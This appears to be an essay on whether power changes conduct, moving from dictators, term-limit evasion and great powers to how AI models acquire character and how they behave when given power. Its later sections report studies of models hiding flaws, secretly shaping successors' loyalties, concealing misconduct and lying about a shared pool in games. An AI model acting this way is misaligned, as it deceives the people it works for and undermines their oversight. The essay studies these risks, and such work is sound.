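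Sulla had killed his leading opponents and settled tens of thousands of his veterans in Italy, so he had little to fear as a private citizen. Diocletian's case is better evidence of character because he can be compared with his co-emperor Maximian. Both had ruled for about twenty years, and Diocletian had Maximian abdicate on the same day he did. Maximian later tried twice to regain power, while Diocletian refused an invitation to return.

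Washington's example may have mattered less than its reputation suggests. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) credit him with the custom of American presidents serving at most two terms, but they also cite Bruce Peabody's view that the custom grew out of Americans' wider anxiety about centralized power. When Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, his party refused to nominate him.

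A list of famous resignations doesn't show how often rulers give up power, because it leaves out those who stayed and those who left so routinely that nobody made a story of it. Ancient writers mention dozens of Roman dictators before 202 BC and none who kept the office by force, so Cincinnatus did what dictators normally did when he resigned. Diocletian, by contrast, was the first emperor to retire voluntarily, more than three centuries after Augustus founded the monarchy. Dictators held office for a limited time among rivals who expected their own turn in power, while emperors had no time limit and a living former emperor was a danger to his successor.

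### How often leaders leave by the rules

The Archigos dataset (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, *Introducing Archigos*) records how the leaders of 188 countries gained and lost office. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku summarizes the version for 1875 to 2004. Of 3,025 periods in office, 1,955 (65%) ended according to the country's normal rules, 184 (6%) when the leader died naturally and 60 (2%) when the leader retired because of ill health. Most of the rest ended irregularly, for example in a coup, or had not ended by 2004.

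The 65% includes prime ministers whose parties replaced them and presidents who lost elections, many of whom could not have stayed if they had tried, so it doesn't measure how often rulers give up power voluntarily. It also weights short and long periods in office equally. If one country changes its prime minister every year for 30 years, and a dictator rules another for the same 30 years until a coup removes him, 30 of the 31 departures (97%) follow the rules, although the dictator ruled for half of the combined time.

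### Presidents at the end of their last term

A president who reaches the end of his last permitted term is a better test, because he has to leave on a known date even if he is popular. Versteeg and colleagues found 234 such occasions in 106 countries from 2000 to 2018. They counted 60 serious attempts to get around the limit, of which 40 succeeded. They write that about a third of presidents tried, but their counts give 26%. In six of the 60 cases, a past or future president stood to benefit, not the one in office.

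| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

No president in the study ignored the constitution. A term limit is easy to understand, so an open violation would give opponents an obvious reason to protest. Amending the constitution makes staying in office legal, but it gives opponents time to organize.

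All 16 proposals to abolish term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 proposals to add one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents asked for unlimited terms and weaker ones asked for one more. This probably explains the difference, rather than voters and legislators preferring the more extreme request.

Resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his party and of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After the amendment passed the Senate, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building. Cartes then announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

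Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful evasions. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and the essay calls it the only court ever to halt an attempt. That is a little too strong, because the essay also describes a case in Guatemala. The president and his wife announced a divorce in 2011 because the constitution barred a president's relatives from succeeding him, but the Supreme Court still refused to let her run.

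### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Leaders have continued to evade term limits. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a report for the democracy research group Freedom House, counts at least 36 countries whose current leaders changed the rules on terms or benefited from such a change. That total can't be compared directly with the 40 earlier successes, because a count of current leaders overrepresents those who stay in power longest.

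In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened terms from five years to six. Chad's military government abolished its limits that October, and Djibouti's lawmakers removed an age limit that would have stopped their president from seeking a sixth term. Guinea-Bissau's president had postponed an election for a year, but the army overthrew him in November 2025, soon after the vote.

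Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted 216 to 42 in June 2026 to extend President Emmerson Mnangagwa's term, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The change moves the 2028 elections to 2030. *Zimbabwe Ends Direct Presidential Elections in New Amendment* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the version signed in July also lets parliament, instead of voters, choose the president.

Some long-serving leaders do lose power peacefully. Viktor Orbán, who had no term limit, lost Hungary's election in April 2026 after 16 years as prime minister. Parliament then limited prime ministers to eight years in office (South China Morning Post, *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs*, 2026).

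The record looks worse when we count countries instead of presidents. *Holding the Line*, from the National Democratic Institute, an American organization that supports democracy abroad, covers 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had adopted term limits. By January 2026, 16 had respected them consistently, 20 had evaded or removed them, and seven, including Zimbabwe, had not yet faced a test. Only 44% of the countries that had faced a test passed it. One president who stays puts a country in the second group, even if others left on time. The first group, however, includes Mali, despite its two recent coups.

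### Why some presidents leave

When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Forty years later he is still president, after parliament removed first the term limit and then the age limit. His long stay does not show whether he was lying in 1986, changed as he ruled, or found that he had more to lose by leaving than he expected.

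Baturo, in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits* (2014), studied presidents since 1960 and found that whether they tried to stay depended on what they stood to lose by leaving. Where officials can use their positions to get rich, leaving means giving up a large income. Presidents also worry about prosecution and loss of status. Alexandre Debs (2016) found that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterward.

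Angola shows why a president might doubt that retirement is safe. José Eduardo dos Santos stayed for years beyond his original term by repeatedly delaying elections, then retired in 2017 although he could have run again. The new president came from his party, yet within three years a court had frozen the assets of dos Santos's daughter and prosecutors had put his son on trial. Whatever the merits of those cases, other presidents could see that choosing a loyal successor might not protect their families. The risk that a successor won't stay loyal also helps explain why four of the six attempts to rule through a successor failed.

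If fear of losing everything keeps presidents in office, they should find it easier to leave when they can return. Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games* (2020), argue that presidents are more likely to obey term limits that let them run again after a term out of office than permanent ones. A president's motives are the same under either kind of limit, so the difference would be a response to incentives. But temporary limits also give an outgoing president a reason to install a weak successor and come back, as Vladimir Putin did in Russia.

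Parties can also make presidents leave, because ambitious colleagues want their turn. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's party held 87% of the seats in parliament, but he could not get the votes for a third term in 2001. Mexico's ruling party manipulated elections for decades, yet its eleven presidents between 1938 and 2000 each served only a single six-year term. It is unlikely that all eleven were indifferent to power, but other politicians in the party could become president only if the current one left.

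Earlier handovers probably have a similar effect. Once several presidents have left on time, officials expect the next one to leave too, and fewer will risk helping him stay. Versteeg and colleagues found that evasion was rare in established democracies, while about half of presidents elsewhere tried to stay. But established democracies also have stronger parties, richer citizens and safer retirements, so we cannot tell how much the handovers contribute.

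All this makes leaving on time weak evidence of good character. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not tried because he knew he would fail, and the data don't distinguish him from a president who never wanted to stay.

The 26% figure could therefore be consistent with very different amounts of restraint. If only half of the 234 presidents had a realistic chance of staying, and none of the others tried, then 60 of 117, or 51%, tried to stay. If only 70 had a realistic chance, 86% of them tried and just ten left when they could have stayed. To measure character, researchers would need to know what each president believed about his chances, which is much harder to find out than whether he left.

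### Do states expand when they can?

States have no police force above them at all. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that this makes powerful states aggressive whatever their character. He makes five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers always have some ability to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
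4. Survival is every great power's main goal.
5. Great powers act rationally.

From these he concludes that a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and no rival dominates another. It will therefore look for chances to gain power and take them when it expects to gain more than it loses. This is an incentive-shift theory, because it applies even to states with peaceful aims. A weakness is that almost any restraint can fit the theory if we decide afterward that the state would have lost more than it gained by expanding.

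The United States after the Civil War seems a difficult case for Mearsheimer. It had the world's largest economy by 1890, but for decades it took little territory overseas and kept an army of only about 25,000 men. Fareed Zakaria argues in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that it held back because its government was weak, even though the nation was rich. Presidents and secretaries of state often wanted to expand, but they had few officials, little money and a Congress that resisted them. As the federal government grew stronger in the 1890s, it began to act on those ambitions. In 1898 it annexed Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain.

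Zakaria's account resembles disclosure, because many leaders had wanted to expand long before they could. In his account, a country's wealth counts as leverage only to the extent that its government can use it.

Three later books find more variety in how states behave as power shifts. David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) argues that an established power may cooperate with a rising one because trade or an alliance benefits it now, while the danger is distant and uncertain. The rising state also has a reason to be patient, since it will be stronger later, so its good behavior during the rise is poor evidence of its aims.

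In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), Stacie Goddard argues that the way a rising state justifies its actions affects whether established powers resist it. Prussia defended its 1864 war against Denmark partly by appealing to treaties, which helped persuade other powers to tolerate the war. Japan's justifications for seizing Manchuria in 1931 failed to persuade the United States. But a state can appeal to shared rules sincerely or because doing so works, and other powers may not learn which until the state has grown stronger.

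Joshua Shifrinson argues in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) that rising states support a declining great power that could help them against other rivals, and are more likely to exploit one that could not. The United States helped Britain after 1945, when it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union. In 1989 and 1990 it took advantage of Soviet weakness to bring a reunified Germany into NATO, the Western military alliance. Its treatment of Britain would have been a poor guide to how it would treat the Soviet Union.

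These findings are evidence that stronger states don't always become more aggressive. They are weaker evidence that any state has a lasting disposition toward restraint, because all three authors explain much of the variation in states' behavior by what each state stood to gain.

### Sixteen shifts in power

The best-known estimate of how often a rising power's challenge to a ruling one ends in war comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison lists 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 ended in war. He calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

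The 16 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, a standard 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 16 would run from about 48% to 93%. Steve Chan's *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) criticizes how Allison selected and interpreted his cases, and the total depends heavily on judgments about which states were rivals and when one rivalry ended and another began. Historians are also more likely to notice a power shift that ended in war. If the list missed ten peaceful ones, the share that ended in war would fall from 75% to 46%.

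Even if the count of 12 wars were complete, it would not show how many states became more aggressive as they grew. A war can begin because the rising state attacks, because the established state attacks first out of fear, or because an ally draws both in. In Thucydides's own example, Sparta, the established power, voted for war.

### What China says it wants

China's power has grown enormously since the 1980s, so scholars have looked for signs that its aims have grown too. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by President Xi Jinping. It concluded that China wants to keep its government stable and is not trying to replace the United States as the world's leading power. It described China's aims as clear, limited and long-standing, and concerned with its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations.

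The article caused an argument about its method that lasted into the next year. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a commentary defending the approach, points out that a government's repeated messages to its own people shape what they believe, and suggests checking those messages against the government's spending and military posture. This defense is reasonable, since a government that teaches its citizens one goal for decades may find it hard to pursue another. But a state that planned to expand later would have good reason not to announce it.

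*Correspondence*, in the journal *International Security*, contains replies by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) to the original article. According to one reply, in a passage reproduced by ChinaMed (2026), China has acted more often and taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown, even assuming its goals have not changed. The reply cites China's open clashes with its neighbors and criticizes the original article for neglecting them.

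Both sides could be right, because aims can stay the same while conduct changes. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 but for decades had little prospect of taking it by force. If its chance of success rises, the same claim becomes more dangerous. Speeches may show fairly well which territory a government considers its own, but they are a poor guide to how much the government will risk to take that territory.

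### When a state is not one agent

Treating a state as a single agent hides changes in who governs it. Germany under Bismarck, under Hitler and as a democracy after 1949 had different rulers, institutions and aims. If a country becomes aggressive after an election or a revolution, its new leaders may have been aggressive before they took power. The change would then be due to the selection of different leaders rather than the corruption of anyone's motives. The people who decide on a war are often not the people who fight it or pay for it, so talking about "the state's interest" may hide a conflict between them.

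Nor does every expansion express a decision by the government, as the unauthorized conquests in *Inadvertent Expansion* show.

Restraint can be just as misleading. In 1870 President Grant wanted to annex Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic, but the Senate split 28 to 28 on the treaty, which needed two-thirds of the votes. In 1898 supporters of annexing Hawaii could not count on two-thirds either, so they used a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber. The different results don't show that the United States lost its restraint in those 28 years, because the president and half of the voting senators already wanted to expand in 1870.

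## How values are instilled in children and in AI models

A declining great power has little influence over the character of the state that overtakes it. Parents have more influence over their children's character, because they control most of a child's life for about fifteen years. The balance of power later reverses as parents grow frail, and many people in their eighties depend on their children.

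### How parents pass on values

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model how values pass from parents to children. Each parent has one of two traits and tries to teach it to one child. The teaching works with probability d. If it fails, the child copies someone picked at random from society, where a share q of people have the parent's trait. The child therefore ends up like the parent with probability

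d + (1 − d)q.

Parents in the model have "imperfect empathy": they care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own preferences. A devout mother may be sorry that her son has stopped going to church even if he is happier. All parents therefore want to pass on their own trait, but those in the majority can rely mostly on their neighbors to do it. Suppose parents in a minority of 20% succeed in teaching their trait half the time, parents in the majority succeed a tenth of the time, and the remaining children copy a random member of the population. Then 60% of the minority's children and 82% of the majority's take after their parents, and the minority grows to about 26% in one generation. As the minority grows, its parents make less effort, and the proportions stop changing when both groups teach equally well.

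Parents and children are only moderately alike in their values. In 1965, the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high school seniors and their parents. The correlation between parent and child was 0.47 for party loyalty, but only 0.05 for views on whether to allow speeches against religion.

Some of the likeness between parents and children is genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) attributed 43% of the differences in Americans' overall conservatism to genes and 22% to the environment that twins share, which includes their upbringing. For party loyalty, the figures were 14% and 41%. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) estimated that genes account for about 20% of the variation in how generously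 Swedish twins gave money away. Parents pass on half of their genes to each child, so if nothing else made them alike, a trait that is 20% genetic would have a correlation of only about 0.1 between parent and child. These estimates assume that families don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

Upbringing clearly matters, then, but children don't end up with exactly their parents' values. Most parents can accept that, because their safety in old age depends on their children treating them honestly, which is much narrower than sharing their outlook. A son who votes for the other party can still look after his father's money honestly.

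### When parents come to depend on their children

Parents can keep some leverage over their children by holding on to their money. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) argue in *The Strategic Bequest Motive* that parents often use inheritances to pay children for their attention. In their model, a parent sets a minimum amount of attention, and a child who falls short loses his or her share to the others. The threat works only if the parent has someone else to leave the money to. They found that wealthier American parents heard from their children more often, but only if they had at least two children. In the honesty condition, the inheritance acts as a future wage that the parent can still withhold. Lear lost this leverage by giving away his kingdom while he was alive.

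Perozek (1998) challenged this finding in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*. Using a survey with more information about the children, she found that the link between wealth and attention was fragile. Perhaps wealthy parents differ from others in ways that also affect how often their children call.

European evidence gives the theory some support. *The strategic bequest motive* (Angelini, 2007) used data on 14,690 adult children in ten countries. Children had more contact with parents who had more property, mainly housing, but money in the bank made no difference. Angelini suggests that a house is a more convincing promise of an inheritance because a parent can't easily sell it in secret. Children also kept in closer touch where the law let parents leave more of their estate to whomever they liked. But the ten countries differ in many other ways, and parents may hold on to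 a house because their children visit. Angelini tried to correct for the second problem by using parents' education and the number of rooms in their home to predict their wealth, though both might affect contact directly.

Calling a parent is also very different from caring for one. About half of the Americans who look after an adult without pay do so for a parent or parent-in-law, according to a 2020 survey by the National Alliance for Caregiving and AARP, an organization for older people. That figure doesn't measure how many parents needed help and got none.

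Surveys of abuse give closer evidence of what people do when a relative can't stop them. Ron Acierno and colleagues (2010) surveyed 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over by telephone. They found that 5.2% said a family member was currently exploiting them financially, 4.6% reported emotional abuse in the past year and 1.6% reported physical abuse. The survey missed people too ill to answer, who are the easiest to exploit. Claudia Cooper and colleagues (2009) instead questioned 220 people in England caring for a relative with dementia. In the previous three months, 52% reported behaving abusively at least occasionally, mostly by shouting or insulting, but only 1.4% reported any physical abuse.

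The abusers in both studies included spouses and other relatives as well as children, and carers presumably understated what they had done. Still, serious abuse seems uncommon, even when the victim can neither complain effectively nor rewrite a will. Minor cruelty is common, and exhaustion probably explains more of it than greed does. The worst children may not appear in the dementia study, because they never became carers.

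This is fairly good evidence that care can outlast the parent's power, but upbringing is not the only cause. People have an evolved capacity for attachment, parent and child have usually loved each other for decades, and siblings, neighbors and courts are often watching how the parent is treated.

### How a language model gets its character

Developers form a language model's dispositions in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights until it predicts well what comes next in a huge collection of text, most of it written by humans. To predict the words of an angry customer or a fictional detective, the model has to represent that character's beliefs, aims and temperament. In post-training, developers train the model on conversations and reinforce the replies they prefer.

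*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. When a model learns to give a certain reply, it also becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

This explains some odd results. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws in computer code without telling the user, and it began expressing a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

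In Bisin and Verdier's terms, post-training is like a parent and the pretraining text is like the rest of society. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the pretraining text matters. They trained four fairly small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. The synthetic documents had described situations similar to some of the scenarios but not the others.

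| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. The advantage also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But a multiple-choice answer has no consequences for the model, so the test measures what the model predicts an AI would do more directly than it measures what the model itself would do with a real opportunity.

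Good conduct can also spread from one subject to another. In the 2026 OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual post-training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Another model received such training only in health conversations but improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one coding test that invites cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations brought no significant improvement, so the gains seem to depend on rewarding the traits themselves.

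A score of 0.40 still leaves a lot of cheating, and these models are not uniformly good or bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. Hartshorne and May found correlations of around 0.2 between tests of children's honesty. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but for both models and children, a good score on one test is weak evidence of how they will do on another.

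The Assistant may also not account for everything a model does. Some people picture the underlying model as an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Others see it as more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues lean away from the strong version of the mask theory, partly because a post-trained model continuing text outside a conversation behaves much like one that has only been pretrained.

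They also report an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a request for help with mass poisoning, and had it continue the user's words. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version without post-training had no clear preference, on average, across variations of this test. So training the Assistant changed what the model wrote even when it was writing someone else's part. If much longer post-training produced aims that don't belong to any character, knowing the Assistant's character well would not be enough to predict what the system would do with power.

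### Corruption as a human adaptation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that an AI need not share the human weakness for power. In his account, evolution favored people who sincerely believed they should replace a corrupt leader for the good of the tribe, but who exploited the position once they had it. They did not plan to exploit it, but doing so helped them leave more descendants.

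Yudkowsky concludes that humans should follow a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it seems justified, because they can't trust their judgment on the subject. He argues that power would not corrupt a well-designed "Friendly AI", meaning one built to have good values, because it would lack the evolved tendency that corrupts humans.

The argument is sound within its limits, since AI does not have to repeat human evolution. Its account of humans is less secure, because the story about our ancestors is only plausible and the laboratory evidence that power changes people's motives is weak.

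Language models could also learn the pattern of corruption by power without inheriting the adaptation, because they learn from text by and about people whom power corrupted. Yudkowsky's essay does not discuss this route. Marks and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a model might treat its own history as a story. They mention *Breaking Bad*, a television series in which a mild chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord. An Assistant in such a story could be sincerely helpful for a long time and then become harmful without having planned to. The training text also describes people who gave up power, such as Cincinnatus and Washington, and experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that developers can change the balance between the two kinds of example.

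Even if an AI were immune to corruption, the other explanations of changed conduct would still apply. A system that had always had a goal its developers opposed could pursue it once nobody could stop it, which is disclosure. A system with ordinary goals might take control because that had become the easiest way to achieve them, which is an incentive shift. Neither explanation requires an evolved taste for power. Yudkowsky's claim is only about an AI whose designers have already given it good values, so it doesn't conflict with his warnings about other AI systems.

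### Honesty without a chance of being caught

Developers might try to copy the better side of human nature in AI, but it is unclear how much of that better side depends on other people being able to punish us. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues both sides of this question in a dialogue with himself about a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain and has something like the human desire for approval.

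Byrnes's pessimist argues from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, but only because he could be caught. A vastly more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would hold it back.

The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, though they don't expect either to catch them in the ordinary way. Byrnes also worries about being caught in a lie that the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is sure is right. If he feared only disapproval, the opinion should bother him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest, and that imagining being caught is mostly a symptom of that pride.

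The pessimist answers that pride may depend on occasional contact with real people who can object, since people with unchecked power do start to behave badly. The optimist responds with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble, though the optimist admits that his power was not absolute. Lee is also a single example, selected because he behaved well, so his case is weak evidence about rulers in general.

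Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that learns honesty by seeking a person's approval will probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest wins approval just as well as being honest. He is more hopeful about honesty that grows out of disliking confusion and enjoying understanding things, which could become part of how the AI sees itself. He admits that this plan is convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand how it works in humans.

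His evidence is mainly introspection, but Abeler and colleagues found in die-roll experiments that people want both to be honest and to look honest, which fits his distinction. An AI that had learned only to want to look honest might pass every test its developers could check.

### Safe motives that are not human-like

Carlsmith asks whether a safe AI's motives have to resemble human ones at all. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that such systems would cause a catastrophe if they became powerful enough. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that a world shaped entirely by slightly wrong goals could be worthless to humans.

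But he thinks developers only need a system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown, rather than one they would trust to run the world. The motive to reject them applies to the system's actions, not to the long-term future, so it can be imperfect in many ways and still work. He compares this to software that classifies pictures, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes that no human would make.

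He divides an AI's motives into four parts: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to rogue behavior as such (H in the clerk's inequality), how much it fears failure (qP), and how much it wants what power would bring (part of G). As a system gains leverage, failure becomes less likely and the fear of it matters less, so good conduct depends more on the aversion to rogue behavior.

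The comparison with parents supports Carlsmith's case. Children's values differ a good deal from their parents', yet few adult children rob their parents, so a specific restraint can hold without close agreement about everything else. The comparison with image-recognition software is less reassuring, because that software doesn't search for images it will get wrong. A capable system that wants some outcome may search for a way to get it that its aversion doesn't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives make it harder for humans to predict where the gaps are. He thinks that relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, and that developers who have to do so at first should stop as soon as they can.

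### Fixed weights and lifelong learning

People keep learning after a promotion. Two years as a finance manager can change how a former clerk thinks about the firm's money, and nobody can restore her earlier outlook. If developers stop changing a model's weights when they release it, holding power can't alter its underlying dispositions in this way. But its behavior still depends on its input, and power can change that input a great deal.

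Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how much a hostile instruction can affect models' behavior without changing their weights by telling them to play a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with the extra training fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Gentler influences can matter too. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual Assistant character.

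A system in a powerful position would receive requests, flattery and opportunities that its testers never tried. Over months of work, its context (the text it can take into account at one time) might fill with records of what it had got away with. It might also store notes. A note such as "the auditors never check transfers under $5,000" could be accurate and harmless when the system wrote it, but still affect what it did a month later.

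Strictly speaking, conduct that got worse in this way would be disclosure, because the weights already contained the tendency to respond badly to such notes. To the principal it would look like corruption, because the change would be gradual. Unlike with a finance manager, the principal can erase the notes to restore the original model, or run a copy on similar notes beforehand to see what happens. But testers can't try every possible history, and the principal can erase the notes only while still in control of them.

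A model with fixed weights could also influence later models. In one scenario that Tice and colleagues used, an AI must choose whether to give its successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The influence could be unintentional too, because text about earlier AI systems ends up in the training data for later ones. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training before post-training, so an AI that controlled a small part of a successor's training at that stage might have a large effect on its character.

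Continual learning, in which a model's weights change while it is in use, would make corruption in the full sense possible. Suppose a system managing a budget hides an overspend, nobody notices, and the result counts as a success. An update based on that result would make the system more likely to hide the next overspend. The system would not need an evolved taste for power to be corrupted this way, because the updates would reward misconduct that goes unnoticed.

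The damage might also spread beyond budgets. Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice, then tested them on a set of general alignment questions. A model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, scored 0.46 lower than before. The model trained on beneficial traits scored only 0.07 lower. That is encouraging, but the second model had also received far more training of other kinds, which may explain some of the difference.

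By 2026, continual learning existed in research prototypes and some narrow products. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on short passages and update its weights from them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passages from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions, in cycles of about two hours. The company still ran the training and decided when to release each version.

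With continual learning, a test in January would be weaker evidence about the system in June, and copies of one model that did different jobs could develop different characters. The principal could also use it to correct a system every day, but only while the principal decides what counts as success.

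## AI models given power, and which human cases apply to them

Researchers have begun to give language models power over other models in simple games, where they can run the same model with and without power. Selection can't explain a difference in conduct when the researchers assign the roles, but it might when the models elect the one who holds power, as they do in some games. The power is also small, and it ends with the game.

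### A game with managers and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a game for five agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. A token in the pool returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns most by giving nothing, although all five earn more if everyone gives than if no one does.

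In most versions, one agent is the manager, who sees what each agent gave and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target three. Every five rounds, the agents make speeches, send private messages and elect a manager.

Punishment by a manager made selfish workers contribute more often. Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok contributed in every round and Qwen in 56% to 76% of rounds, though Qwen kept breaking promises.

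The researchers then paid the manager five extra tokens a round and counted private offers to trade favors for votes.

| Model | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Incentive shift predicts this increase, because the salary made the office worth more. But the prompt told every agent to maximize its own earnings, so an agent that bought votes was doing what the researchers had asked.

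How a model behaved as a worker was a poor guide to how well it managed. Groups under Grok earned nearly as much as groups under Claude, the best manager, while GPT-4o, one of the most reliable workers, ranked fifth as a manager. Someone who promoted the best worker could therefore have chosen badly, though these rankings measure skill more than honesty.

The models' honesty also varied with the rules. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of them, respectively, when the manager punished anonymously. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the models' honesty is fragile, but these differences may be chance. They ran each version only five times, and results varied widely even between groups with the same setup. In two experiments that included groups with no manager and no messages, Gemini gave something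 in 96% of rounds in one and 55.5% in the other.

### Kings over a shared resource

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 a round. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, so a full pool would last if together they took no more than half of it each round. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed.

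In the unequal versions, one copy moves last, after seeing what the others took. This copy is either a "boss", who can take up to $30, or a "king", who can take everything left. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool, which they can't see. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds in five runs of each version.

| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who announces the pool's size |
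|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The kings played by these six models announced a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which would encourage the others to take less. Borah also renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" for two of the models, and those models behaved much as before. This is evidence that they were responding to the rules and not imitating greedy kings from stories.

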